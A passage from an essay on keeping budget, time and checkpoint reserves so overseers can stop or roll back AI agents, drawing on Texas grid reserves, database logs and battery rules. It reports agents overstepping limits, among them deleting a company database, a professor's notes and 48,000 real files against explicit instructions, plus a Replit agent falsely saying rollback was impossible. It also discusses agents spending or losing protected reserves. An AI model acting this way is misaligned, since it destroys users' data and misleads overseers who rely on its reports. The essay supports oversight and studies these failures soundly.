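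An agent's operator can draw on other evidence, such as rollbacks of similar work done by people or tests with planted faults. It should also try a range of probabilities. If the reserve stays the same when every probability doubles, the estimate is good enough. In the migration with v at $1, doubling the probabilities raises the chance of needing more than $80 from 3% to 6%, which is above c/v, so the best reserve rises from $80 to $130.

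### The loss is hard to price

Estimates of the value of lost load vary widely. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), a survey of Texas customers, put it at about $35,000 per MWh for a one-hour outage. ERCOT recommended that figure for planning, while its market curve used $5,000. According to RTO Insider's *operating reserve demand curve (ORDC)* page, federal regulators allowed MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, to raise its figure from $3,500 to $10,000.

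A difference as large as the one in Texas could greatly change how much an agent should hold in reserve. If the migration's operator sets v at $1 when the true loss is $7, the true c/v is about 0.7% instead of 5%, and the right reserve is $180 instead of $80.

The rule also holds only if every missing dollar does the same damage. For some rollbacks, running out of money partway is as bad as not starting. If customer accounts work only when all their records match, for example, a rollback that runs out $5 short may be useless. The operator should then compare the cost of a larger reserve with how much it reduces the chance of any shortfall. At 5 cents per dollar held, raising the reserve from $80 to $130 costs $2.50 and makes a failed rollback 2 percentage points less likely, so it is worthwhile if a failure costs more than $125. Raising it again to $180 costs another $2.50 and removes the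 remaining 1-point risk, which is worthwhile if a failure costs more than $250. For most companies, a customer database with mismatched records would cost more than that.

An operator who cannot estimate v can work backwards from the reserve they would choose. Choosing an $80 reserve at a holding cost of 5 cents implies that each missing dollar does less than $1.67 of damage, because above that level the 3% chance of needing more would justify a larger reserve. The overseer may find it easier to reject the $1.67 figure than to estimate v directly.

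### When need and depletion rise together

The calculation so far assumes that the reserve is intact when the order comes, but rollback orders often come in runs that have gone badly. An agent that misunderstands the old database may retry its copying jobs, call its model more often and take up the engineer's afternoon with questions, while also writing the errors that somebody will later want undone.

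Suppose the operator holds $80, but in one run out of ten the agent's unrecorded charges use up half of it before anybody notices. The average shortfall rises from $2 to $2.40 a run if this happens at random, but to $6 if it happens in exactly the 10% of runs that end in a rollback order. The average reserve is the same in both cases, so an operator who checked only that average would see no difference.

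Power grids have the same problem in severe weather, when customers use more electricity and power stations fail more often. Mieth and colleagues assumed in their severe-weather variants that 40% of gas plants' unexpected failures happen during two bad weeks a year, which makes a failure in those weeks about ten times as likely as the annual average. *Dynamic operating reserve procurement improves scarcity pricing in PJM* (Lavin, Murphy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a demand curve for reserve on a large grid in the eastern United States. In that curve, the chance of power stations failing depends on the temperature, so the value of reserve changes with the weather.

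An agent's operator could likewise use different probabilities for runs that show signs of trouble, such as repeated tool errors or unusually high spending. If such signs made each kind of rollback five times as likely, the chance of needing more than $130 would rise from 1% to 5%. With c/v at 2%, the best reserve would then rise from $130 to $180. The operator has to raise the reserve early, because an agent can't set aside money it has already spent.

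The budget rule prevents some of this depletion, but a difficult run can still exhaust the only engineer who could check the rollback.

### A fixed minimum with an economic top-up

If c/v is above 10% in the migration example, the cheapest choice is to hold no reserve. A busy operator might well arrive at such a figure, since the cost of holding money back is visible in every run, while the operator has to guess the loss from a rare shortfall. The overseer would then be unable to roll back any run that needed it.

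A fixed minimum avoids this because it does not depend on the estimates. It also suits losses that do not grow steadily with the size of the shortfall. ERCOT's 3,000 MW is the amount it considers necessary to avoid a system-wide failure, a different kind of loss from cutting off one district for an hour. For the migration agent, the equivalent minimum is the $10 and 15 minutes needed for a stop, plus a working stop command and a credential for restoring records. The operator can then apply the c/v rule to the money for the rollback.

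Combining the two approaches helped Texas somewhat in 2026. The faulty model had set the required quantities too low, but the slowest kind of reserve was cheap, so the demand curve led Texas to buy more than the requirement, which narrowed the gap. An agent's operator can't count on the same help, because these extra purchases shrink when reserve becomes expensive. For an agent, that happens when the deadline is near and every dollar has a use.

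There is also a serious case against holding a minimum whatever it costs. *Market Implications of Alternative Operating Reserve Modeling in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Davoudi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a hard requirement, which the market must meet, from a soft one, which it may miss at a set penalty. Under a hard requirement, the cost of the last megawatt has no limit. The Texas minimum is soft, since even the fastest reserve has a top value of $9,052.

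Minimum reserves also tend to grow. Writing for the market monitor, McDonald (2026) argues in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* that ERCOT's targets are well past the point where adding reserve stops making blackouts less likely. The reserve immediately available averaged more than 11,000 MW in 2025, against about 5,000 MW from 2016 to 2022, and the old demand curve added an average of only 2 cents per MWh to the price of electricity. McDonald warns that excess reserve holds prices down, which weakens the incentive to build power stations that Texas will need later. ERCOT replies that solar and wind output varies and batteries run down, so having plenty of reserve at one moment does not guarantee enough an hour later. McDonald answers that such risks would have shown up as shortages, which have become much rarer. The drop in shortages is good evidence about ordinary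 days, but weaker evidence about another storm like the one in 2021.

A high minimum reserve would rule out small tasks for agents. An agent with $150 to spend could never start if the required reserve were $180, even if its work was trivial to undo. The minimum should therefore depend on what the agent can damage, and the overseer should be able to waive it. Suppose the migration agent is down to its last $10, and a batch has stalled halfway, leaving those customers unable to log in. Finishing the batch would take $3. Under a rule with no exceptions, the customers would stay locked out to save money for a stop order that may never come. The overseer can decide whether to spend it, as long as the agent has to ask and cannot release the money itself.

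## Count what holding the reserve costs

The rule for the best reserve size uses c, the cost of holding one more dollar in reserve, which the migration example set at 5 cents. To find c, an operator has to estimate what the reserved resource would have earned if it had been used, which economists call its opportunity cost.

Suppose a power station can produce 100 MW, each MWh costs $30 to generate, and the market price is $50, so the owner makes a $20 profit on each MWh sold. If the grid operator asks the station to hold back 10 MW, the owner forgoes $200 an hour, even though the station burns no extra fuel. The owner will want at least that much in return. According to Potomac Economics' *2023 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2024), the price of reserves in Texas includes this forgone profit.

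The cost changes with the price of electricity. At $25 per MWh, the station would lose money by generating, so holding capacity back costs nothing. At $500, it gives up $470 an hour for each megawatt it holds back. Reserve is most expensive when power is scarce, which is often when the grid is most likely to need it.

Payments to reserve providers can be a small part of the total cost. *A Causation-Based Framework for Pricing and Cost Allocation* (Ribeiro, Street and colleagues, 2025) describes a small grid that runs on the N-1 rule and has three generators and 120 MW of demand.

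| Generator | Capacity | Cost per MWh | Output with no reserve | Output with reserve | Reserve held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | $20 | 100 MW | 65 MW | 0 |
| 2 | 60 MW | $50 | 20 MW | 30 MW | 30 MW |
| 3 | 70 MW | $100 | 0 | 25 MW | 35 MW |

Generators 2 and 3 can offer at most 65 MW of reserve between them, so generator 1 can't safely produce more than that. The grid costs $5,800 an hour to run, compared with $3,000 if it held no reserve. Only $500 of the extra $2,800 pays for the reserve itself. The other $2,300 is the added cost of replacing some of the cheapest generator's output with power from more expensive ones.

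The company also gives up more for the migration agent's reserve than the budget suggests. The agent holds back $90 and 2.25 hours for a stop and a rollback of 40 batches. If no order comes, the company gets the $90 back and loses only the work that money could have paid for in the meantime, but it can't get the hours back.

### The Texas reserve that doubled prices

In June 2023 ERCOT introduced the ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service (ECRS), a reserve of capacity that can start producing within 10 minutes, mostly batteries and gas turbines that are switched off. In many hours it nearly doubled the ten-minute reserve ERCOT bought. Total reserves rose to about 8,000 MW, from about 4,000 MW in 2020.

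Most of the trouble came from how ERCOT withheld this capacity. Every five minutes, its dispatch software sets each power station's output. The software could not use the new reserve until staff released it by hand, and they generally did not. When demand was high, the software ran out of other capacity and set prices as high as $5,000 per MWh, as if Texas were short of power. The operating reserve demand curve, which prices real shortages, usually showed no shortage.

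Potomac Economics, the state's independent market monitor, reran the software for the same period with 75% of the withheld capacity available. By this estimate, withholding that capacity had doubled average prices from June to December and added about $12.5 billion to the cost of electricity in the market. For comparison, *2023 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (McDonald, 2024) valued all the energy in that market in 2023 at $30 billion.

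The $12.5 billion is the price increase multiplied by all the electricity that customers used, but most suppliers had fixed their prices in advance or owned power stations. On average, less than 20% of the electricity was bought directly at the five-minute market's prices. Potomac Economics therefore concluded that customers probably bore only a fraction of the cost, though high prices also make later contracts more expensive. Most of what customers did pay was presumably extra income for generators rather than wasted fuel or equipment.

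From 10 June to the end of August 2023, ERCOT paid suppliers $608 million for the reserve. Potomac Economics estimated its benefit at $12 million, based on how much it reduced the chance of cutting customers off and a value of $20,000 for each lost MWh. The payments were about 50 times the benefit. Even if the model understated the danger tenfold, the reserve would have cost about five times what it was worth.

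The problem returned during a winter storm in January 2024. Potomac Economics' *Independent Market Monitor (IMM) Report* (2024) estimated that withheld reserve added more than $90 million to energy costs over three days.

### The rules for releasing the reserve

Aurora's press release *Weather and thermal plant outages rather than ancillary services* disputed the monitor's account, attributing the high prices mainly to extreme heat and breakdowns at power stations. The summer was very hot, and Texas broke its record for electricity demand 49 times. But the monitor compared two runs of the software for the same hours and changed only the amount of capacity available, so the weather can't explain the difference between them. The weather may explain why withholding capacity did so much damage, since there was little capacity to spare.

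ERCOT defended a cautious approach to releasing the reserve. Its *ECRS Manual Deployment Triggers* (2024) proposed a fixed rule. Staff could release capacity once the software had been at least 40 MW short for ten minutes, and the capacity's owners would have to offer it at $750 per MWh or more. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, argued that without such a rule the control room would make more arbitrary decisions. The $750 minimum was a compromise negotiated with market participants, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT responds to IMM criticisms of its handling of ancillary services*.

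In comments to the state regulator, Potomac Economics (2024) objected to both parts of the rule and estimated what different versions would have cost in 2023.

| Release rule | Extra market cost in 2023 |
|---|---|
| ERCOT's actual practice | $12.5 billion |
| Release after a ten-minute shortage, with a $750 minimum price | $5.7 billion |
| Release after a ten-minute shortage, with a $100 minimum price | More than $3.6 billion |
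| Release when the software forecasts a shortage ten minutes ahead | Almost none |

The first three figures come from simulations, and the last is the monitor's estimate for its own proposal. ERCOT would have bought the same amount of reserve in every case, so the cost depended heavily on the rules for releasing the reserve as well as on its size.

Releasing the reserve early need not leave the grid with less reserve. Suppose ERCOT releases 500 MW of idle turbines and the software starts them. Demand has not changed, so other power stations reduce their output by 500 MW and now have 500 MW of headroom. The reserve is now on machines that are already running, which can respond at once and can't fail to start. Potomac Economics found that in tight conditions the reserve typically moved to about seven units, which in most cases could deliver the full amount within ten minutes.

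ERCOT's board backed the proposed rule in June 2024, but the regulator rejected it the next month. The regulator dropped the minimum price but kept the trigger, according to RTO Insider's *Texas Commission Rejects ECRS Rule Change* (2024). When the trigger was met, ERCOT planned to release the reserve in small blocks, keep some back to restore the grid's frequency after a sudden loss, and recall the rest once the shortage ended, according to its *TAC Report* (2024).

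### Scheduling energy and reserve together

The market software that Texas adopted in December 2025 schedules energy and reserve together, a method called joint optimisation or co-optimisation. This saves money by keeping the reserve where it displaces the least valuable work.

In an invented example, two stations can each produce 100 MW. Station A generates at $30 per MWh and station B at $45. The grid needs 150 MW of power and 50 MW of reserve. If an earlier auction has assigned the reserve to A, A produces 50 MW and B produces 100 MW, at a cost of $6,000 an hour. Software that schedules power and reserve together runs A at full output and keeps the reserve at B, which costs $5,250 an hour, $750 less for the same amount of reserve.

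Potomac Economics predicted that the false shortages would disappear under this system, because the software can use every power station and sets very high prices only when capacity is actually short. Ribeiro and colleagues cite several studies in which joint markets, like those in California and the eastern United States, perform better than the separate auctions common in Europe. They also note that many joint markets still take a fixed reserve requirement as given. Joint optimisation can meet that requirement cheaply, but if it is set too high, the grid still pays for reserve it doesn't need.

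### Reserves that can work while they wait

Applying the Texas lesson to agents is an inference, and it works only for some resources. A megawatt released for ordinary use becomes available again once another generator takes over. The agent can't recover money that way after spending it, so the money for a rollback has to stay unspent until the overseer accepts the work.

Machines and people held in reserve can do other work if they can return quickly. Suppose a company pays an engineer $60 an hour to wait in case the migration needs a rollback. Over 10 hours that costs $600, far more than the $90 in the agent's reserve. If the engineer does other work that can be dropped within a few minutes, the cost of keeping the engineer available is close to zero. Spare computers can run low-priority jobs that the operator can end at any time. The operator has to include the time needed to recall people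 and machines in the time reserved for the rollback.

Releasing the reserve late can also waste it. Suppose the overseer has checked 30 of the 40 batches and found them sound, but nobody has recorded the approval. The budget program still holds $60 and 90 minutes for undoing those batches, so the agent may run out of time and stop when it could safely have used the reserved minutes. The program should release that reserve as soon as the approval is recorded.

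### What checkpoints cost in time and memory

To be able to roll back, an agent also has to keep saving its state. A checkpoint of a programming agent has to include both the agent's files and the memory of its running programs, because a program restored without its files may try to use data that no longer exists.

Many systems save all memory and files at every checkpoint. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) observed that only about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files change between steps. Their system saves just those changes while the agent is waiting for the AI model to reply, so the agent loses no time.

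They tested it on recorded runs of an agent that fixed bugs in open-source software by trying several approaches and backtracking. The runs averaged 26 checkpoints and 28 restorations each.

| System | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 0.011 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
| E2B | 1.07 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| Copying the files and repeating earlier commands | 0.31 seconds | 14.2 seconds |

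Saving and restoring state took 1–2% of the running time with DeltaBox and 39–51% with CubeSandbox and E2B, two existing systems for running agents in isolation. The agents in those measurements saved their state constantly, however. If the migration agent saved its own working state once per batch, its 40 checkpoints would take about 43 seconds out of 10 hours at E2B's speed, so faster checkpoints would save it little time.

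Memory can be a bigger problem than time. Without limits, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints and kept growing until the machine ran out. Dong and colleagues offer three remedies:

- The system can keep fewer checkpoints ready in memory and restore the others from disk, which takes about 0.009 seconds instead of 0.002.
- It can skip full checkpoints after steps that only read files, which made up 77% of the total in one test. To return to such a step, it has to repeat the reading.
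- It can delete checkpoints that the agent's search will never return to.

The last remedy needs care if the checkpoints also serve as a reserve. The overseer may want to return to a state that the agent has ruled out, so the operator has to mark those checkpoints as protected.

DeltaBox restores only what is inside the agent's isolated environment. Dong and colleagues note that changes to a remote database need other measures, such as compensating actions. The migration agent could recover its scripts and notes in milliseconds, but it would still have to put the customer records back batch by batch. Restoring a checkpoint can also cause new problems outside the environment. Ding and colleagues discuss research on restorations that repeat an action that has already taken effect or revive a permission that should have expired.

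### When checkpoints help with the task

Checkpoints can also offset some of the resources they use by helping agents with their tasks. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a command for returning to an earlier checkpoint when they were stuck. The system records the state of the files at every step. After a rewind, it restores the files and the agent's context, and adds a note about what went wrong.

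On 82 engineering tasks, an agent using the model GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time when it could only carry on from where it was, and 87.8% when it could rewind. It succeeded 78.0% of the time when it restarted from the beginning with notes on earlier failures. On a second set of tasks, rewinding raised the success rate by less, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

Zhuang and colleagues do not report how much time, storage or model use the system added, so these results don't establish whether the checkpoints were worth the overhead. They also set no limit on running time, steps or tokens, and an agent with such limits might gain less. By design, a rewind adds little model use, because the system reads the model's earlier replies from its log instead of requesting them again.

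Another of their tests suggests that partial checkpoints are a bad way to save money. When the system restored the agent's context but left the files as they were, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding. An agent that has forgotten changes still present in its files is probably wrong about what those files contain.

The evidence for all such systems comes mostly from laboratories. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a review published in November 2026, found only one study of agent applications in ordinary commercial use, apart from agents that run cloud services. Its advice on agents otherwise relied mainly on code repositories and test environments.

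### Share the reserve

Operators that rarely need their reserves at the same time can reduce the cost by sharing one, as the countries of continental Europe do on their common power grid.

Suppose five teams each run a migration, and each has a 10% chance of needing $80 for a rollback. Separately they would hold $400 in total. Sharing a $240 fund would save them $160 and still cover any three rollbacks. If the teams' needs are independent, the chance that four or more need a rollback is about 1 in 2,200.

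The saving depends on that independence. If all five teams use the same AI model and there is a 1% chance that an update makes every migration go wrong, the fund falls short at least 1% of the time, more than 20 times as often as it would with independent failures. The teams should look for shared causes before they pool their money, and agree on who comes first if the fund runs out.

The teams also have to divide the cost of the reserve. Ribeiro and colleagues propose charging generators according to how much reserve is needed in case they fail. Most grid operators instead spread the cost among electricity suppliers in proportion to consumption. If a sixth team joined with a rollback that could cost $300, the fund would have to grow by at least $60, and that team could pay for the increase. It would then have a reason to break its task into smaller parts.

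### Make the stop or rollback smaller

The migration's operator could shorten the halt by having the copying jobs check for a stop order after writing fewer records. If the jobs could close down in 6 minutes instead of 15, the reserve for a stop would fall from $10 to $4, and the agent would have 9 more minutes to work.

Running half as many jobs would cut the cost of the halt to $5, but the copying would take about twice as long. That is a poor trade for this agent, which has less time to spare than money. Running fewer jobs would suit a task with a distant deadline, and would also give the overseer more time to find a fault before it spread to many batches.

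Operators who have an agent refuse actions that are hard to undo can lose a lot of useful work. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR, a check that blocks an action unless it finds an adequate way to reverse that action. On simulated airline tasks, the check raised the average scores of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the score of the model that had done best without the check fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and the same model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17.

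It is often better to break the task into small transactions, which are groups of actions that the system either accepts or undoes as a whole. Kang and colleagues describe STRATUS, a system that uses agents to repair faults in cloud services and saves a checkpoint before each transaction. The system uses a single number for the fault's severity to decide whether to keep the changes or have its undo agent reverse them. Limiting the size of each transaction also limits how much the system may have to roll back.

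In the migration, the overseer could approve and close every 10 batches. The agent would then never have more than 10 batches to undo, and the reserve for a rollback would fall from $80 and 2 hours to $20 and 30 minutes. The price is more human checks. Suppose each check takes 20 minutes:

| Method | Most batches to undo | Rollback reserve | Latest time for work | Waiting for checks | Time left for work |
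|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 40 at the end | 40 | $80 and 2 hours | 7.75 hours | None | 7.75 hours |
| Approve every 10, and wait for each check | 10 | $20 and 30 minutes | 9.25 hours | 1 hour | 8.25 hours |
| Approve every 10, and work during the checks | 20 | $40 and 1 hour | 8.75 hours | None | 8.75 hours |

In the second row the agent waits three times, after batches 10, 20 and 30. It gains half an hour overall, but if each check took 30 minutes it would gain nothing. In the third row it starts the next 10 batches while the overseer checks the previous 10, so it needs a larger reserve but loses no time. This works only if the overseer finishes each check before the agent finishes the next 10 batches.

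STRATUS avoids the wait by using a measurement instead of a person. This is reasonable when the measurement detects the harm, as it may when a website is down. The same approach would be risky for the migration, because a database full of misspelt names can run normally.

Closing a group also means that the agent no longer keeps a reserve for undoing it. If the overseer approves the first 30 batches and notices the corrupted names only after the fortieth, the agent has enough to reverse only the last 10. The operator can release the money and time but keep the saved copies for a few more weeks. The company could then still reverse the first 30 batches, but it would have to find another $60 and 90 minutes, and preserve any changes that customers had made since.

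## Keep the reserve where the task cannot spend it

If an agent can spend its reserve on the task, only its own restraint protects the reserve. Suppose the migration agent has a single account holding $1,000 and instructions to keep $90 for a stop and a rollback. Late in the run, the bill reaches $910, two batches have stalled, and another round of calls to the model would probably fix them. If the agent uses the reserve to pay for those calls, no payment fails and the work continues normally, so the overseer may not find out that the reserve is gone until a rollback is needed.

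The operator can leave the reserve with the agent, give it to a separate program, or have the overseer hold it.

| Who holds the reserve | What keeps the agent from spending it | How the arrangement can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | An instruction | The agent loses, misreads or overrides the instruction |
| A separate program | The program refuses the payment or deletion | The agent gets around the program, or the program applies a bad rule |
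| The overseer | The agent has no access | Nobody is available when the agent has to stop |

Self-restraint is flexible and needs no extra software. An agent could decide to spend $3 of the reserve to finish a stalled batch rather than leave customers locked out. But the model that is trying to finish the task also decides whether the task may use the reserve. It may also lose the instruction to protect the reserve during the run, just as compaction apparently removed an instruction from OpenClaw's context window.

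A separate program such as the Airlock applies the same rule however close the deadline is, and it responds within moments. An overseer who holds the reserve personally protects it best from the agent but responds more slowly. If a manager took 15 minutes to transfer the money for a stop, the copying jobs would run up another $10 in the meantime, as much as the stop itself costs.

The migration's operator can therefore divide the reserve. The budget program holds the $10 for a stop, which it uses as soon as the order arrives, and the $80 for a rollback, which it pays out only when the overseer orders one. The saved copies of the old records go into the overseer's storage account, where the agent can add files but cannot change or delete them.

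### Where the copies were when agents deleted the originals

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database in April 2026. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found mismatched credentials during a routine task and tried to fix the problem by deleting the volume (the unit of storage) that held the database. The deletion took 9 seconds. The agent had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. When the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but the deletion shows that the agent's access allowed it to delete the volume, whatever its instructions were.

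The outage lasted 30 hours. "Reservations made in the last three months are gone," Crane said, but the company recovered its data two days later. His remark suggests that the newest copy the company could reach was about three months old, though Mallett does not report where the backups were or how the company recovered the data. An operator listing the saved copies should record their age as well as their location, because with only a three-month-old copy, PocketOS would have had to reconstruct three months of bookings.

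On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He recovered the files from Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach. Dropbox normally copies deletions as well as edits, so a synchronised folder alone would have lost the notes too, but the service also keeps earlier versions on its own servers.

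Cross describes a case from September 2026 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted about 48,000 of a project's real files in 103 seconds, despite explicit instructions to change only a test copy. It deleted more than 450 files a second, so an overseer would have had little chance to intervene. The test copy only appeared to be separate from the real files. A directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder appear inside another, led the agent to misjudge where the copy ended. An operator who keeps a reserve in a folder marked "do not touch" runs the same risk. It is safer to give the agent an account that has no permission to delete the reserve by any path.

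An overseer also needs a way to check what is in the reserve without asking the agent. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur. Replit's checkpoints could reverse the deletion, but the agent had told Lemkin that this was impossible. A Replit spokesperson told the trade publication IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated. The company then had the agent search Replit's documentation before answering such questions. A status page run by whoever holds the copies would be more reliable than the agent's answers.

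IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* also describes two ways to make copies during the work. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends making critical changes with a fixed script, which can write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact steps to restore it. At a cleaning company, a second agent collects new records in a temporary store, and an employee can reverse the change if an agent overwrites a good record. In the migration, the script that moves each batch could write its undo file to the overseer's storage before it changes anything.

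### How databases and file systems set space aside

Microsoft's database program SQL Server has a built-in reserve for rollback. It groups changes into transactions and records each change in a log before writing it to the database on disk. Depending on the type of change, the log record contains either the operation or copies of the data from before and after the change. To undo the change, SQL Server performs the opposite operation or restores the earlier copy.

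Undoing a transaction also takes log space, because the program records the undo steps. If a transaction could fill the log with its changes, the program would have no room to reverse them. Microsoft's *SQL Server transaction log architecture and management guide* explains that each transaction therefore reserves enough log space for its own rollback. The amount depends on the operations, but it generally equals the space used to log them. The program frees the reserved space when the transaction completes.

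Suppose the log has 100 megabytes free and cannot grow. Once a transaction has logged 50 megabytes of changes, it has reserved the other 50 for undoing them. The next change does not fit, so the program reports an error, but it can still reverse everything the transaction has done. Under an ordinary cap, the transaction could have filled all 100 megabytes with changes, leaving no space for the rollback.

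This reserve grows with the work, as R does in the extended budget rule, and the database program manages it without relying on whoever is making the changes. It takes up about half the available log in this example, compared with the 8% of the budget reserved for the migration agent's rollback, but disk space is cheap enough that few users are likely to mind.

The migration's reserve has to last longer, though. SQL Server can free the space when a transaction completes because it will no longer have to undo that transaction, but the migration's overseer may discover corrupted names hours after a batch has gone into the new database.

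Holding a reserve for too long also causes problems. SQL Server cannot discard log records written since its oldest unfinished transaction began, so a transaction that stays open can fill the log and block other people's work. Similarly, if nobody checked the migration's batches, the reserve held for them would build up until the agent had to stop.

File systems have a different problem when a disk is full. ZFS, a file system common on storage servers, writes changes to unused space instead of overwriting the old data, so even deleting a file takes some free space. Without a reserve, a user with a full disk might be unable to clear it. FreeBSD's *MFV r268455*, a note on a change to that operating system's code, describes a reserve of 1/32 of the storage pool, or 3.125%, with a minimum of 32 megabytes. For a pool of 10 terabytes (10,000 gigabytes), the rule works like this:

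| Free space left | What the file system still allows |
|---|---|
| More than 312.5 gigabytes | Everything |
| Between 156.25 and 312.5 gigabytes | Deleting files and most administrative commands, but not most ordinary writing |
| Less than 156.25 gigabytes | A few operations that free space or change users' storage limits |

Some users resented the loss of space. In a FreeBSD mailing-list discussion, *No more free space after upgrading to 10.1 and zpool upgrade*, one objected that "3% of a large pool is a lot of bytes". A developer had added a setting that could halve the reserve, but advised against using it because a nearly full disk already performs badly. The developer also pointed out that UFS, an older file system, reserves about 7.5%.

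The reserve does not always work. In the forum thread *Adjusting spa_slop_shift*, a user with no available space left could not delete anything. The only fix the user found was to boot another operating system from a USB key and shrink the reserve to 1/256 of the pool. Someone with outside access may therefore have to release the last of the reserve.

The migration's operator could also use separate levels, though this is an inference from file systems. Suppose the operator sets aside $20 for investigating faults, on top of the $90 reserve. Ordinary work would stop when $110 of the budget remained. The agent could then use up to $20 to find out what had gone wrong, and only a stop or a rollback could use the last $90.

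### Batteries that sold reserve and ran out of charge

A battery on a power grid is closer to an agent, because its owner can use the same stored energy for ordinary business or for reserve. A gas turbine with 50 MW of headroom can generally use it for as long as the fuel lasts, but a battery with 50 MW of spare output and only 10 MWh of charge can sustain that output for 12 minutes. If the owner has sold most of the energy before the grid operator calls for the reserve, the battery can deliver the promised power only briefly.

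In June 2023 ERCOT proposed a rule to prevent this. Companies that sold reserve from a battery would have to keep the battery charged enough to deliver it, and ERCOT would report certain failures to the official who monitors reliability. ERCOT's *NPRR Comments and Position Statement* (2023) calls the growing number of batteries selling reserve a "critical reliability issue".

Battery companies objected strongly to ERCOT's rule for its ten-minute reserve. According to Energy-Storage.news, a battery had to hold two hours of charge for every megawatt, so 10 MW of reserve would tie up 20 MWh. A battery that delivered 10 MW for half an hour would fall to 15 MWh and have to recharge, taking power from the grid during a shortage. Joint Commenters' *NPRR Comments* (2023) warned that the rule would withhold energy when the grid most needed it. The budget rule for agents avoids this mistake because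 the time reserved for a shutdown counts down as the shutdown proceeds.

ERCOT accepted part of the criticism, and its *NPRR Comments* (2023) proposed lowering the required charge steadily over each hour. A battery providing 50 MW of the ten-minute reserve would need 50 MWh at the start of the hour, 25 MWh halfway through and none at the end. If it also provided reserve in the next hour, it would again need 50 MWh at the start. Energy-Storage.news' *Revised ERCOT state-of-charge rules ‘an improvement’ but still impact availability* (2023) reports that the energy company Gridmatic called the revised rules an improvement but said they would still limit what batteries could offer.

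*NPRR Comments* (2023) raised another objection, that the rule would punish companies for a possible failure when penalties for actual failures already existed. This argument is reasonable where the grid operator calls on reserves often enough to expose the companies that cannot deliver, but it is less convincing for agents. An agent's operator might go through a hundred runs without ordering a complete rollback, and a penalty after a failed one would not restore the customers' records.

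The energy emergency that ERCOT declared on 6 September 2023 supported its case. Several batteries that were supposed to be providing reserve ran out of energy, according to Woodfin (2024), in *PUCT Remand of NPRR1186*. ERCOT's board approved the revised rule in October and asked for stronger penalties.

The state regulator nevertheless rejected the duty to stay charged by 3 votes to 0 in January 2024. Energy-Storage.news quotes Commissioner James Glotfelty as saying that "every resource fails". Utility Dive reports that the commissioners thought the rule might be discriminatory, because gas and coal plants faced no similar penalties. They also feared that it would slow battery construction, when ERCOT expected about 8,000 MW of new batteries over the next few years and only about 1,000 MW of new gas plants.

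Woodfin explained that after the decision, ERCOT would judge batteries only by the megawatts they had available, no matter how briefly they could sustain them. But the regulator kept another part of the proposal, which requires ERCOT's dispatch software to consider each battery's charge when assigning it work and to leave enough for its reserve. The final version passed on 12 April 2024, according to GridBeyond's *What does NPRR1186 mean for FTM batteries?*

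Texas therefore gave up on making owners restrain themselves but kept a separate program that protects the reserve. The regulator based its decision on fairness and investment, so the decision is not evidence that the program works better. But the program has a practical advantage, because it can protect the charge before a call instead of penalising the owner afterwards.

The joint scheduling that Texas adopted on 5 December 2025 also applies to batteries (Drake, 2026, *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*). The software may assign a battery only what its charge can support (ERCOT, 2026). Before the change, ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2023) described checks against minimum and maximum charge levels that the battery's side sends to ERCOT. The protection therefore depends on the accuracy of those readings. An agent's budget program should get the balance directly from the bank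 or cloud provider rather than from the agent.

The required duration depends on the type of reserve. ERCOT's *NPRR1339* (2026) records the latest correction, which took effect on 1 December 2026 and removed leftover references to a two-hour duration for the ten-minute reserve.

| Type of reserve | How long a battery must be able to sustain it | Charge needed for 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation, which corrects small imbalances continuously | 30 minutes | 5 MWh |
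| Responsive reserve, which reacts to a sudden fall in frequency | 30 minutes | 5 MWh |
| ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service, available within 10 minutes | 1 hour | 10 MWh |
| Non-Spin, available within 30 minutes | 4 hours | 40 MWh |

The four-hour figure is still controversial. The software assigns reserve for five minutes at a time, so a four-hour requirement ties up 48 times the energy the battery would need for one interval. Utility Dive reports that the independent market monitor recommended one hour, which would tie up 12 times the energy needed for one interval. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2025) bases the longer requirement on past forecasting errors and on how long the grid had needed this reserve, which was more than four hours on 13 May 2022 and 2 March 2025. The regulator sided with ERCOT in July 2025.

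Both sides have a point, because they are measuring different things. Each assignment lasts five minutes, but an emergency may last four hours. An agent's operator faces the same choice. If rolling back 40 batches would take 2 hours, a budget program that checks every half hour still has to keep the full 2 hours in reserve, because it cannot recover missing time once the rollback has begun.

The longer requirement does have drawbacks. Drake reports that batteries' share of Non-Spin fell slightly under the new system, while their share of the ten-minute reserve grew. On the system's first day, the top price of Non-Spin was about three times its 1 December peak of $25, according to Canary Media's *Texas’ energy market redesign could leave battery developers in limbo*. The high price did not return over the following days, so it may have reflected caution about the new system more than a lasting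 shortage of batteries. ERCOT plans to review the durations.

### Keep the reserve from becoming a reason to accumulate

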